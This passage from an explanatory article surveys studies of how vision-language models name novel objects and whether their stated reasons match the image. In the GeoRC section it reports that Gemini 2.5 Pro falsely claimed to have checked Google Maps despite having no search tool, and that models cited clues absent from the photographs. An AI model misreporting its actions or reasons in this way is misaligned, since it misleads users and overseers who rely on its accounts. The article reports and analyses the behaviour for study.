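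The main difference was that models kept accepting the word for much longer than people did. By level 10 of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average rating had fallen below 3 ("somewhat disagree"), while most models were still between 4 and 6. By the last level, people also rated the invented objects about two points lower than the familiar ones, presumably because a battered chair is still recognisably a chair. The models' ratings were nearly the same for both.

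In the caption test, models used the made-up words most readily for invented objects and least for familiar ones, which already had a name. A further check makes this less convincing as evidence of learning. Tür and colleagues showed Qwen2-VL 1,000 pairs of completely different objects and asked whether both could have the same made-up name. It rated 30% of the pairs 6 ("agree"), mostly when the second object was fully invented. Each person in the study saw five unrelated pairs as an attention check, and none failed. Qwen2-VL may partly have been following a much simpler rule, that a strange word goes with a strange object.

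### Giving the new word to the unnamed object

That rule is sometimes sensible. Young children tend to assume that each thing has one name, so if a parent asks for "the blicket" and the child sees a duck and an unknown toy, the child picks the toy. Psychologists call this the mutual exclusivity bias. *MEBench* (Thai, Stojanov and colleagues, 2025) tested this bias in vision-language models without showing them an example of the new word.

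The researchers placed 64 unusual 3D shapes among common toys in computer-generated rooms and asked, for example, "Where is the dax?" The model had to mark the right object. The shapes came from public 3D libraries, so a model could have already seen some of them. But they paired words and shapes at random in each run, so there was no fixed pairing to memorise.

Their score uses only scenes in which the model correctly found the familiar objects. If *a* is the probability that it puts the new word on the new object, and *b* the probability that it puts the word on a familiar one, the score is:

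$$\mathrm{ME}=\frac{a-b}{a+b}$$

The best model, CogVLM, scored 0.47 with one familiar object in the room, so it chose the new object about 2.8 times as often as the familiar one. With two familiar objects, its score fell to 0.05. Gemini 2.0's score dropped from −0.06 to −0.42, but it had failed to mark anything for the new word nearly 90% of the time.

Much of the fall, which averaged 0.46 across six models, comes from the scoring, though Thai and colleagues attribute it to the harder scenes. A model that picked an object at random would score 0 with one familiar object and −0.33 with two, because there are then two wrong objects to pick. CogVLM's margin over random choice fell only from 0.47 to 0.38. Four of the six models still did worse than random choice with two familiar objects, scoring below −0.33. All six models are now several generations old.

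Listing the objects in the prompt ("a dog, a cat, and a dax") raised every model's score. For a model that already recognises the dog and the cat, the list adds only a reminder that neither is the dax. So some models evidently already had the information they needed but did not use it.

### One example and a few counterexamples

A single labelled picture leaves open what the label refers to. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine illustrated this with a speaker who says "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean the rabbit, some part of it or something else in the scene. In *What Makes a Gavagai?*, Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026) tested models on this problem by giving them one picture that fits a new concept and a few that do not.

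Each animal in their synthetic pictures has one of eight shapes, one of five textures and one of five patterns. Suppose the positive example is a cat with sheep's wool and tiger stripes, and the counterexample is a horse with the same wool and stripes. If the concept depends on a single attribute, it must be the cat's shape, so a scaly cat with leopard spots belongs to it and a woolly pig with leopard spots does not. If only the counterexample changes, to a feathered cat with tiger stripes, the attribute must be the wool and both answers reverse.

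To find out how much visual similarity could achieve, the researchers also tested frozen image encoders, meaning encoders that they did not train any further. An encoder has no access to the question and cannot work through alternatives. A fixed rule compares its embeddings, much as the nearest-neighbour baseline does with training images. A new picture *q* counts as fitting the concept if it is more similar to the positive example *x*<sup>+</sup> than to the *J* counterexamples on average:

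$$\cos\big(e(q),e(x^+)\big)>\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\cos\big(e(q),e(x_j^-)\big)$$

If a vision-language model does no better than this rule, its answers give no reason to think it did anything more than compare pictures.

Ogata and colleagues ran a second test with real photographs of 297 species, nearly all animals, that biologists had formally described since 2025. The counterexamples came from the same genus, family, order, class or phylum, and the researchers blacked out the backgrounds. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the share of fitting pictures the models accepted and the share of other pictures they rejected. Guessing would give 50%. For the column marked "with hint", the researchers told the models that the concept depended on exactly one of shape, texture and pattern.

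| System | Synthetic, no hint (%) | Synthetic, with hint (%) | New species, average (%) | New species, same genus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (encoder) | 60.8 | – | 72.2 | 65.4 |
| DINOv2 (encoder) | 60.8 | – | 75.5 | 63.9 |
| SigLIP (encoder) | 61.5 | – | 73.6 | 68.4 |
| BioCLIP 2 (encoder for organisms) | – | – | 78.4 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 55.1 | 65.9 | 85.4 | 72.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.5 | 67.1 | 83.4 | 72.3 |
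| GPT-6.1 Terra | 71.4 | 88.6 | 86.2 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 74.8 | 90.4 | 85.2 | 76.2 |

With the hint, the two commercial models beat the encoders by almost 30 points on the synthetic pictures. Without it, the lead is 10 to 14 points, which is a fairer comparison because the encoders received no hint either. But the score without the hint probably understates what the models can do. A model could take the concept to be "a woolly cat," which fits every example it was shown, and still be marked wrong.

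The encoders' low scores don't show that every kind of similarity fails. An encoder that scored similarity by counting shared attributes would get every answer right if each counterexample differed from the positive example in only one attribute, as the horse does above. It would make mistakes when each counterexample rules out only one possibility, as a plain woolly horse and a feathered horse with tiger stripes do. For example, it would wrongly accept a woolly pig, which shares one attribute with the positive example and, on average, half an attribute with the counterexamples. Its balanced accuracy in such cases would be 67%. The real encoders scored only 57–58% on these cases and 63–64% on the easier ones, largely because their embeddings reflect shape much more than texture or pattern.

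On the harder cases, GPT-6.1 Terra scored 87.4% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 90.2%, well above this idealised encoder. They must have combined the counterexamples in a better way than averaging. They did not necessarily use step-by-step deduction, because the same attribute count would give perfect answers if the rule used the most similar counterexample instead of the average.

The new species are weaker evidence on both points. The encoders do much better on them, and BioCLIP 2 reaches 92.0% when the counterexamples come from the same class, against 95.5% for GPT-6.1 Terra. Qwen3-VL 32B scores below the encoders on the synthetic pictures without the hint but roughly matches the commercial models on species. Judging species apparently depends more on seeing fine detail than on eliminating alternatives. People may also have photographed a newly described species for years under the name of a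 relative, and its description may have appeared before developers finished collecting data for models released in 2026.

A model can fail such a test because it misreads the pictures or because it reasons badly. Ogata and colleagues separated these causes by giving models a correct written list of every picture's attributes. InternVL3.5 38B, an open model, scored 95.9% with the correct lists and 68.1% with lists it had made itself, so most of its errors came from misreading the pictures. Qwen3-VL 32B scored only 77.7% with the correct lists but 100% when it was also given the rule, so it could apply the rule but often couldn't find it.

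### Withholding words instead of objects

A model tested on an invented object has never seen pictures of it, its name, or the two paired together. Training experiments can withhold only the pairs, which shows whether a model can name a pictured object with a word it knows only from text.

Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, did this with general words such as "bird". They joined an image encoder that had never trained on text to a language model and trained only the projector between them, using yes/no questions about 1,216 specific kinds of thing, such as crows and parrots. In the strictest version, no training question included "bird" or any of the other 52 general words. The model still did better than chance when asked whether a new picture contained a bird. Performance was close to chance with a randomly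 initialised language model, which had learned nothing from text, so the link from crow to bird must have come from the language model's training on text.

The researchers then scrambled the training labels. When they paired "crow" with pictures of kayaks and "cardinal" with pictures of hummus, the model no longer extended "bird" to new pictures of these things. When they shuffled names only among birds, so that "crow" meant a penguin, the model did about as well as before. In a smaller experiment, they swapped entire categories, such as by giving the names of birds to school supplies. The model scored 51.5 on the withheld general words, compared with 57.5 without the swap and 34.7 for a baseline. The difference between the scores with and without the swap was not statistically significant. So the pictures under a general word had to resemble one another, but they did not have to show what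 the word really means.

In *Prompt the Unseen*, Jung, Yu and Shim (2025) trained a projector on 1,780 names of things in photographs and withheld 1,246 others, including "boat" and "clock". They then asked the model to choose the right name from four options, all from the withheld group, so it could not succeed by ruling out names it had trained on. Accuracy was 74.2% on withheld names and 84.2% on trained ones, compared with 25% for guessing. With an encoder that had never trained on text, the figures were 72.7% and 84.2%. Training on many different names mattered more than having many pictures of each.

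These results seem to conflict with those of Gideoni and colleagues, whose model mentioned objects such as pizza far less often after training without the relevant pairs. Part of the explanation may be that a multiple-choice question supplies the name. A model that had read about glove stretchers but never seen a captioned picture of one might therefore choose the name from a list but not produce it unaided. In both studies the encoder and the language model were already trained, so "unseen" means only that the projector had not trained on the object.

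### Familiar parts in a new object

An invented object can still have familiar parts. A model that has never seen the ceramic dome on legs has probably seen domes and legs, so a correct answer might show only that it recognised the parts. Results from the dax study give this objection some support. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average rating rose from 40% to 90% as the similarity between the two pictures' CLIP embeddings rose from 0.6 to 1. Molmo-2's ratings rose by only 2%, so similarity does not explain every model's ratings equally well.

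To test the objection, a researcher would have to keep the parts and change how they work together. Suppose the model sees a new tool called a dax, whose tips move apart when someone squeezes the handles. It then sees two more tools. One has the same handles and tips, but its levers cross, so squeezing the handles closes the tips. The other looks different, perhaps with a bent strip of metal in place of the levers, but squeezing it opens the tips. The tester explains that "dax" refers to what a tool does and asks which of the two is also a dax. A model that relies on similar parts should choose the first tool, while one that works out the action should choose the second.

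Without the explanation, the first tool would be a reasonable answer, because people often name things by their shape. The tester should also run a frozen encoder on the same pictures and keep only the sets in which it favours the wrong tool. Otherwise, a correct choice could again come from overall similarity. The test needs many such sets, covering several mechanisms, because a model may simply have learned that an X-shaped pair of levers closes when squeezed.

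Graded changes would also help here. As the tester redraws the levers in small steps, an answer based on resemblance should drift gradually, while one based on the mechanism should stay the same until the levers cross and then change. The fully invented objects in the dax study cannot provide this test because they have no stated function, so none of their parts is diagnostic. The Gavagai pictures come closer, since the right answer changes while the pictures being asked about stay the same, but the concepts depend on attributes such as wool or stripes rather than on how parts fit together.

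Even a model that passed would be relying on something familiar, such as how levers behave, as people do. That is no longer a convincing objection to calling it reasoning if the model's answer follows from how the parts are arranged in cases where the parts alone would suggest a different answer.

### From an invented tool to the glove stretcher

A model that works out what invented tools do could have used the same ability on the glove stretcher. But it may have recalled the name instead, just as someone who can solve an equation may remember the answer from last time. Recall would have been quicker if the model had trained on the museum's photograph.

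Failure is somewhat more informative. If a model cannot tell which invented tools open when squeezed, even in large, clear pictures, it is less likely to have inferred "glove stretcher" from the pivot. It could still have done so, because it may know more about real hinged tools than about invented mechanisms.

To name the glove stretcher, the model has to work out that the tool widens something narrow from inside, then connect that action with a name it has learned. Most tests with invented objects leave out the second step. A tester can imitate it by describing several invented tools in words only, for example "a dax opens the fingers of a wet glove" and "a toma holds a hot dish", then showing the model a photograph of one and asking for its name without listing options. Because the descriptions include no pictures, the model can't find the name by matching the photograph to an earlier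 image in the prompt. The descriptions should give each tool's purpose but not its appearance, so that the model has to infer the purpose from the visible parts.

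## Comparing the model's reasons with the image

Most models will explain a name when asked, so a tester can compare the explanation with the picture. In the constructed case, the comparison immediately shows that the picture lacks the serrated edge the model cited. It is harder to tell how the model arrived at "glove stretcher", because it may have used other features. Identifying those features requires a different method from checking the explanation.

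### Scoring a stated reason

To score a stated reason, a tester splits it into single claims, checks whether each is true of the picture, and then asks whether it would support the name. Suppose the model had given a longer explanation of the glove stretcher, with these four claims:

| Claim | True of the photograph? | Would it support the name? |
|---|---|---|
| Squeezing the handles opens the blades | Yes | Yes, since the tool has to widen something |
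| The tool has two handles | Yes | Hardly, since scissors and pliers have two as well |
| The word "gloves" is engraved on one handle | No | Yes |
| The serrated edge grips the leather | No | Hardly, since a glove stretcher works by pushing outwards |

Two of the four claims are true, but only the first is also useful. The claim about the serrated edge is neither true nor useful. An edge that grips leather would suit a shoemaker's pliers better than a tool that has to slide into the finger of a glove.

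Anyone with the photograph can check for serrations, but only someone who knows the tool can judge whether a feature supports the name. These checks also miss what the explanation leaves out. If the model had given only the first claim, it would have scored perfectly without mentioning the blunt, narrow blades. Some researchers therefore count how many points from a human expert's explanation also appear in the model's.

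### Flawed reasons in a medical quiz

In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) made an early count of right answers with flawed reasons. They tested GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI, on 207 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a quiz based on pictures of patients and scans. The model had to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and then reason step by step to an answer. Nine physicians from different specialties graded each part as correct, partially correct or incorrect, using the journal's own explanation as a guide.

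GPT-4V answered 169 questions correctly (81.6%). The physicians found a flaw in at least one part of the explanation for 60 of those answers (35.5%). They found flaws in the image description for 27.2% of the correct answers, in the reasoning for 12.4% and in the medical knowledge for 8.9%. In one case, the model correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but didn't recognise that two skin lesions, shown from different angles, came from the same disease.

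These shares depend on who did the grading. When a second physician graded 34 of the cases, the two graders agreed only moderately on the image descriptions, with a kappa of 0.47, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Physicians who answered more of the quiz questions correctly also tended to find more flaws, so the others may have missed some. Jin and colleagues did not grade any explanations by physicians, so there is no human figure to compare with the 35.5%.

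The model wrote its description before choosing an answer, so the flawed description was part of its input when it chose the right one. Either the flaw didn't matter for the diagnosis, or the model used something else, such as the image or the answer options.

Newer models replaced GPT-4V long ago, but later work suggests the same thing. Using a text-only model, Asadi and colleagues showed that an explanation of a chest X-ray can be convincing without drawing on the scan. Much newer models have also given poor reasons for right answers when identifying where a photograph was taken.

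### Expert explanations of places

In the online game GeoGuessr, players guess where a street-level photograph was taken. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest study of how models' reasons compare with their answers. It uses 800 explanations of 500 scenes, written by three expert players, including the 2025 world champion. All three explained the same 150 scenes, and they divided the other 350 among themselves. A typical explanation lists visible clues and the regions they point to. For example, short roadside posts with a vertical reflector and a black cap suggest Austria or the former Yugoslavia.

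To score a model's explanation, a language model compares each of its points with all the points in the expert's explanation and gives it between 0 and 100 for similarity. The average is the precision, *P*. The same procedure in the other direction gives *R*, which measures how much of the expert's explanation the model covered. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the model makes two points that score 80 and 0, so *P* is 40. If the expert made four points that score 80, 0, 0 and 0, *R* is 20 and the F1 score is about 27. The judge gives no credit for naming the same country, or for a true fact about the country if the expert cited a different kind of evidence.

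| Source of the explanation | Country correct (%) | Match with an expert's explanation (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 90.0–97.3 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.8 | 43.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.2 | 43.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.0 | 42.8 |
| GPT-5 | 88.4 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.4 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 69.4 | 29.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 64.0 | 25.2 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 58.4 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 64.4 | 22.4 |
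| Language model told the place but not shown the image | – | 18.1 |
| Expert's explanation of a different place | – | 1.9 |

Comparing the experts' explanations with one another gives a score of 57. Different clues can lead to the same country, so 57 is a better yardstick for the models than 100. Accurate answers and good explanations don't always go together. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro named the correct country about as often as the least accurate expert, but their explanations scored 13 and 17 points below the experts' average. GPT-4.1 had the best explanations of any model but the lowest accuracy of the five commercial ones.

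The language model without the image is the most useful comparison. It was given the country and city, and it listed clues that one might expect there. It scored 18.1, nearly ten times the score for an expert's explanation of the wrong place. The four open models, which were given the image, scored only 4 to 11 points higher. Talreja and colleagues conclude that these models get very little from the image. But the comparison is harsh on the open models, because the language model always had the right place, while they named the wrong country in 31% to 42% of scenes and their explanations would then tend to cite the wrong clues. They must also have got something from the image to name so many countries correctly.

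A model that has already written "glove stretcher" is in a similar position to the language model that was told the place. It can list features that glove stretchers usually have, and many will be true of the photograph because the tools are so alike. So even a true reason is weak evidence that the model examined the picture. Details that the name doesn't predict, such as a chip in one blade, are better evidence, but they don't show that the model used them to find the name.

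In the low-scoring explanations, models often went straight to a conclusion and then justified it. Some cited road signs or buildings that were not in the image. Others treated a common feature as unique to one country, or mentioned things that are true almost anywhere, such as a blue sky. In one answer especially close to the constructed case, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly placed a scene in Ukraine and said it had confirmed the exact location by searching Google Maps, but it had no search tool.

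The judge compares the model's clues with the expert's without seeing the image, so it marks down a true clue that the expert left out and can reward an invented clue that happens to match. Talreja and colleagues also tried a judge that could see the image, but its scores correlated less with those of human graders (0.50, compared with 0.69). The F1 scores cover all the scenes, including those for which the model named the wrong country, so they don't measure the share of right answers that had poor reasons. The experts also sometimes used the game's compass, which the models did not have.

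The study is about places, and its numbers do not apply to objects. A street scene may contain a dozen separate clues to its location, whereas a glove stretcher has only a few parts, and its blades and pivot make sense only together.

In *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) try to reduce such errors by turning the experts' explanations into short written rules. Their system must connect every major claim to something visible in the picture and to at least one of the rules. That should make its explanations easier to check, but a claim can meet both conditions without having influenced the answer.

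### Do cited clues go with better answers?

If the clues that a model cites are what led it to its answer, its answers should be better when it cites the decisive ones. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Where on Earth?*, tested this with 310 images from online videos in which people work out where a picture was taken. They extracted 861 visible clues from the videos and had volunteers verify them. A judge program then decided whether a model's reasoning used each clue, and they combined these decisions into a score:

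$$\text{clue score}=\sum_i w_i s_i$$

Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the model used clue *i* and 0 if not. The weight *w<sub>i</sub>* is the clue's Shapley value, the average amount it improves the answer over all the orders in which the clues could be added. Suppose clue A alone allows an answer worth 0.4, clue B alone allows 0.2, and the two together allow 1. Clue A adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, so its weight is the average, 0.6. Clue B adds 0.2 or 0.6, so its weight is 0.4. A model that used only clue A would score 0.6. In the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated how good an answer each combination of clues would allow.

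The correlation between the clue score and the quality of the answer was positive but weak in all 16 model set-ups, from 0.12 to 0.39. Even at 0.39, the clue score accounts for only about 15% of the variation in answer quality. When the researchers set o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to reason for longer about the images from YouTube, its answer score rose from 77.2 to 90.1, but its clue score fell slightly, from 0.70 to 0.68. With the same change, GPT-5's answer score fell from 81.9 to 75.6, while its clue score rose from 0.18 to 0.32.

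Qian and colleagues say GPT-5's correlation is low because it shows only a summary of its reasoning. It may have used a clue that the summary leaves out, so a weak correlation doesn't prove that a model ignored the clues. A strong correlation wouldn't prove that it used them either, because a large, clear road sign makes it easier both to mention the sign and to name the place.

In another experiment, the researchers gave some of the models one, two or three of the verified clues in words, along with the image. Answers generally improved, although GPT-4o's sometimes got worse. Because the researchers controlled the clues, this is better evidence of cause than the correlations. It shows that models can use such clues when given them in words, but not that they relied on the clues they cited in their own explanations.

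### Seeing a feature and knowing about it

A false claim in an explanation can come from misreading the picture or from a wrong belief about the kind of object. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) developed a way to tell these causes apart for factual questions about pictures. (They are a different team from the one that altered logos and animals.) One of their questions is where an insect in a photograph is native.

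The researchers first check whether the model recognises the insect. It has to answer yes when asked whether this is a pale tussock moth, and no when asked about three other species. A model that answered at random would pass one time in 16. If a model passes but gives the wrong region, they ask for the region again with the moth's name in the question. A right answer now means the model knew the region but could not retrieve it from the picture alone. Another wrong answer suggests it does not know the region.

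The researchers tested four open models on nearly 7,000 questions about species, celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. The ranges in the table cover all four models and both sets of questions.

| Outcome | Share of questions (%) |
|---|---|
| Model does not recognise the subject | 6–26 |
| Model recognises it but answers wrongly, even when given the name | 37–64 |
| Model recognises it but answers correctly only when given the name | 13–21 |

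The success rates were low, at most 35%, partly because the team had removed every question that any of the models could answer when shown a blank white image.

In some cases, the models could retrieve facts about an object when the text named it, but not from the picture alone. Likewise, when a model answers "glove stretcher" and then explains its answer, the explanation may draw on facts about glove stretchers that had no part in its choice of the name.

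The study's procedure sorts wrong answers, but a tester can adapt it to the constructed case, where the name is right and the reason is false. In separate conversations, the tester asks whether the edge in the photograph is serrated, smooth or scalloped and, without the photograph, whether glove stretchers usually have serrated edges. If the model reports serrations in the photograph, it probably misread the picture. If it reports a smooth edge but answers that glove stretchers are usually serrated, the false reason probably came from that generalization. If it gets both questions right, it probably made up the serrations while writing the explanation. The team warns against reading the study's categories as proven causes.

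### The tag on the horse pictures

All these methods start from the model's stated reasons. Some image classifiers give no reasons, so researchers developed relevance maps to find out which parts of an image they use. A relevance map gives each pixel a number for how much it contributed to the model's score for an answer. The numbers are usually shown as colours over the image.

The best-known discovery made this way comes from Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around it. The researchers used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the classifier's score and works backwards through its layers. In the simplest version, each unit divides its share of the score among its inputs in proportion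 to how much each contributed. If a unit's share is 0.8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. At the end, the relevance *R<sub>p</sub>* of all the pixels adds up to the score *f(x)*:

$$\sum_p R_p=f(x)$$

Two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, both scored well on pictures of horses. One was a deep neural network, and the other was an older kind that uses Fisher vectors, a statistical summary of small patches of the image. The neural network's map highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's map was brightest in the lower left corner, where a small line of text credited the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this text, and nobody had noticed it before.

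The researchers then cut the tag out of the pictures, which greatly lowered the older classifier's score for "horse" but hardly affected the neural network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". The map had highlighted the tag, and these edits established that it affected the older classifier's answer. Accuracy alone could not reveal this shortcut because the test pictures came from the same collection and had the same tags.

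People can also miss what a map shows. The neural network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers' software padded the borders of the others. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. They discovered it only when a program grouped the maps by similarity and the aeroplane maps fell into unusually distinct groups. Changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output. Someone with only one map of a glove stretcher would have no groups to compare.

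### Attention maps in vision-language models

A vision-language model's attention weights provide another kind of map. As the language model processes a word, it gives each image token a weight that controls how much information it takes from that part of the picture. In *VIGOR*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) tested whether these weights are highest in the region that the word describes.

Their test has 1,000 photographs with an average of 31 marked regions each. Every region belongs to one of 3,011 concepts, which range from colours and textures to objects, parts, actions and spatial relations. More than half of the regions came from existing collections. Programs proposed the rest, and three vision-language models voted on whether to keep them. People reviewed 500 of these decisions, and 83% of their ratings were favourable.

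The researchers gave each model a photograph with a prepared caption and recorded the attention from each concept word to the image. All the models had the same captions, so their scores didn't depend on what each would have chosen to mention. The researchers reported two measures:

- **Pointing accuracy** is how often the spot with the most attention lies inside the marked region.
- **Average precision** also takes the rest of the map into account. Suppose a picture has ten spots, the pivot covers two of them, and these rank first and fourth for attention. At the first, one of the one spots counted so far is on the pivot. At the fourth, two of the four are. The average precision is (1 + 0.5) / 2, or 75%.

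The test covered 26 open models from the InternVL, Qwen-VL, Gemma and Ministral families, with 1 to 38 billion parameters. The highest average precision was 31.2%, from InternVL3.5-14B, and the highest pointing accuracy was 38.7%, from InternVL3.5-38B. Random maps scored only 5.8% and 5.7%, respectively, because the marked regions cover about 6% of a picture on average. The models' attention was far from random, but even in the best model, its peak was outside the marked region more than 60% of the time.

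Pointing accuracy was 46.6% for objects and their parts, but 23.9% for textures, materials and shapes. A serrated edge belongs more with the second group, so an attention map would not reliably show where the word "serrated" came from.

The low scores may be due to the maps as much as to the models. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a model may attend to a region without using it, or use evidence that attention doesn't capture. They chose attention over two other ways of making maps because it agreed best with the marked regions, but that doesn't show that attention best reflects what a model used. A faithful map of the older horse classifier would highlight the source tag, so it would score poorly on this test. Agreement with the marked regions also depended on the layer. It was highest in the middle-to-late layers and fell sharply near the end.

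Some evidence suggests that the scores measure more than a quirk of attention. Across 16 of the models, average precision had a correlation of 0.70 with performance on tests of hallucination, which check whether a model mentions things that are not in the picture. But models that are better in general might do better on both. The researchers also tested three models that other teams had trained further to locate things in pictures, and average precision rose by only 0.2 points in each. Training a model to report where something is may do little to change where its attention goes.

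Relevance and attention maps also show only locations, not features. A bright spot on the pivot could mean that the model used the uncrossed levers or that it responded to a shiny rivet. Near-duplicate recall, category recognition and inference from parts could all produce a map that covers the blades and pivot, because all three can depend on the tool itself. A map is most helpful for finding a shortcut elsewhere in the picture, such as a pair of gloves or a caption. Making one requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders do not have for most commercial models.

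### From a false reason to recall

A model that gives the right name and a false reason may still have reasoned, and even if it didn't, it may not have recalled the name from a training picture.

The model may have reasoned from the picture and still given a false reason. It might have mistaken a row of reflections for serrations and inferred the name partly from them, which would be poor inference but not recall. Or it might have inferred the name from the pivot and then put together an explanation from phrases often used about leather tools. The language model in *GeoRC* could produce plausible clues from the answer alone, and mirages show that models can describe details of pictures they never received.

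Human experts can misreport their reasons too. A curator who recognises a tool at a glance may, when asked why, mention a feature that such tools usually have without checking that this one has it. Few people would conclude from this mistake that the curator had memorised a photograph of the tool. *GeoRC* asked its experts to write down their actual thought process but could not check that they did.

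If the model did not reason, it may have recognised the category or relied on a shortcut instead of recalling a particular picture. Neither recognition nor a shortcut requires a chain of reasoning that the model could report, so any explanation it gives when asked might be invented.

A false reason would be evidence of recall only if models gave false reasons more often when they recalled a picture than when they found the name in another way. None of these studies separated recalled answers from the others, so they can't show whether this happens. To test it, a researcher could train some models with a particular photograph and others without it, keep the cases in which both kinds name the object correctly, and compare how often their explanations contain false claims.

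A false reason shows only that the explanation, as written, doesn't justify the name, and that the model described at least one detail of the photograph incorrectly. A reader can't use the missing feature to check the answer, and anyone who learned from the explanation would look for serrations on the next glove stretcher they saw. The error is also a good reason to check the other details in the model's description.

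A tester can learn more by photographing two glove stretchers that differ only in their edges, one smooth and one serrated, and asking the model many times to name each tool and give a reason. If the model mentions serrations equally often for both, its claim about serrations does not depend on the edge in the picture. If it mentions them much more often for the serrated tool, it can usually see the difference, and the original claim was probably an occasional misreading. The tester has to compare the names the model gives the two tools to find out whether the name depends on the edge.

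## Weighing the evidence on one identification

After running several checks on the glove stretcher, the tester has to combine the results, which may conflict. Bayes' rule is the standard way to do this. The tester starts with a probability for each of the four routes, multiplies it by the probability of getting those results if the model had taken that route, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

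### Three results

Suppose the tester has three results. In the viewpoint test, the model still answers "glove stretcher" when the same tool appears from a new angle on a plain background. In the pivot test, it gives the same name after an edit that makes the levers cross. In the reason test, it explains its answer by citing a serrated edge that the tool does not have.

All the figures in the table are assumed to show the arithmetic, not measured from any model. The prior is the probability that the model took a route, given that it named the tool correctly and before any of the three tests is run. The next three columns give the probability of each test result if the model took that route.

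| Route | Prior | Viewpoint | Pivot | Reason | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate recall | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.0480 | 0.34 |
| Shortcut | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0068 | 0.05 |
| Category recognition | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.0840 | 0.60 |
| Inference from parts | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0012 | 0.01 |

The posterior, the probability of a route after the tests, is its product divided by the sum of all four. For routes *H* and results *E*:

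$$P(H_k\mid E_1,E_2,E_3)=\frac{P(H_k)\,P(E_1\mid H_k)\,P(E_2\mid H_k)\,P(E_3\mid H_k)}{\sum_m P(H_m)\,P(E_1\mid H_m)\,P(E_2\mid H_m)\,P(E_3\mid H_m)}$$

The products add up to 0.14, so the posterior for near-duplicate recall is 0.048 / 0.14, or 0.34.

Category recognition is now the most likely route, at 60%. The results nearly exclude inference from parts, and they also reduce the probability that the model recalled a near-duplicate training picture, from 40% to 34%.

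The viewpoint test lowers the probability of near-duplicate recall to 24% and raises that of category recognition to 48%, because a match to one picture often fails from a new angle. The pivot test then lowers the probability of inference from parts from 24% to 4%. Near-duplicate recall rises to 33%, mostly because the probability lost by inference from parts is redistributed among the other routes. The pivot result hardly helps to distinguish category recognition from near-duplicate recall, since it is almost as probable under the first (0.7) as under the second (0.8). The reason test doesn't help at all, since its result has a probability of 0.5 under both.

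The value of 0.1 for inference from parts in the reason test is debatable, because a model can infer a name from the pivot and still describe the blades wrongly. If the value were 0.5, the false reason would not change the probability of any route, and inference from parts would end at 4%, still unlikely because of the pivot test.

Category recognition's lead is less secure. It depends on the model having learned mostly the outline, so that it usually gives the same name even when the levers are crossed. If the learned pattern included the pivot, the 0.7 might be 0.3, and near-duplicate recall would lead with 52%, against 39% for category recognition.

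A photograph of a different glove stretcher would help more than another edit. Suppose the probabilities that the model also names this second stretcher are 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.8 under the four explanations, in the order of the table. If it does, the probability of category recognition rises to 90% and that of near-duplicate recall drops to 6%. If it fails, near-duplicate recall rises to 66% and category recognition drops to 26%.

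### Different starting points

Testers with different knowledge of the training data should start with different priors. The next table keeps the same three results and changes only the priors, again with invented figures. Each group of four numbers is in the same order as in the first table.

| What the tester knows beforehand | Priors | Posteriors |
|---|---|---|
| As in the first table | 0.40, 0.15, 0.30, 0.15 | 0.34, 0.05, 0.60, 0.01 |
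| Nothing that favours any route | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.26, 0.10, 0.62, 0.02 |
| The training data contain the museum's picture | 0.70, 0.10, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.64, 0.03, 0.32, 0.00 |
| The stretcher is home-made and nobody has published a photograph of it | 0.05, 0.15, 0.50, 0.30 | 0.04, 0.04, 0.90, 0.02 |

The probability of inference from parts stays near zero throughout. If the other three priors keep their original proportions, this explanation would need a prior above 95% to end up more likely than not. Testers who disagree about the training data can therefore agree that the model probably did not work out the name from the tool's action.

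They may disagree about near-duplicate recall. After the three tests, it is more probable than category recognition only if its prior was more than 2.3 times as high. A search that finds the picture, or a high influence score for it from retrained models, could justify such a prior. The tests could not replace that information.

The calculation also assumes that the model took exactly one route. A posterior of 60% for category recognition is the probability that the model used that route alone, not the share that the learned pattern contributed to the answer. If the tester suspects that an outline narrowed the candidates and a memorised picture then supplied the name, this mixture should be a fifth row with its own probabilities.

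### When the tests overlap

Multiplying the three probabilities is correct only if the tests are independent given the route, meaning that once the tester knows which route the model took, the result of one test doesn't help predict the result of the next.

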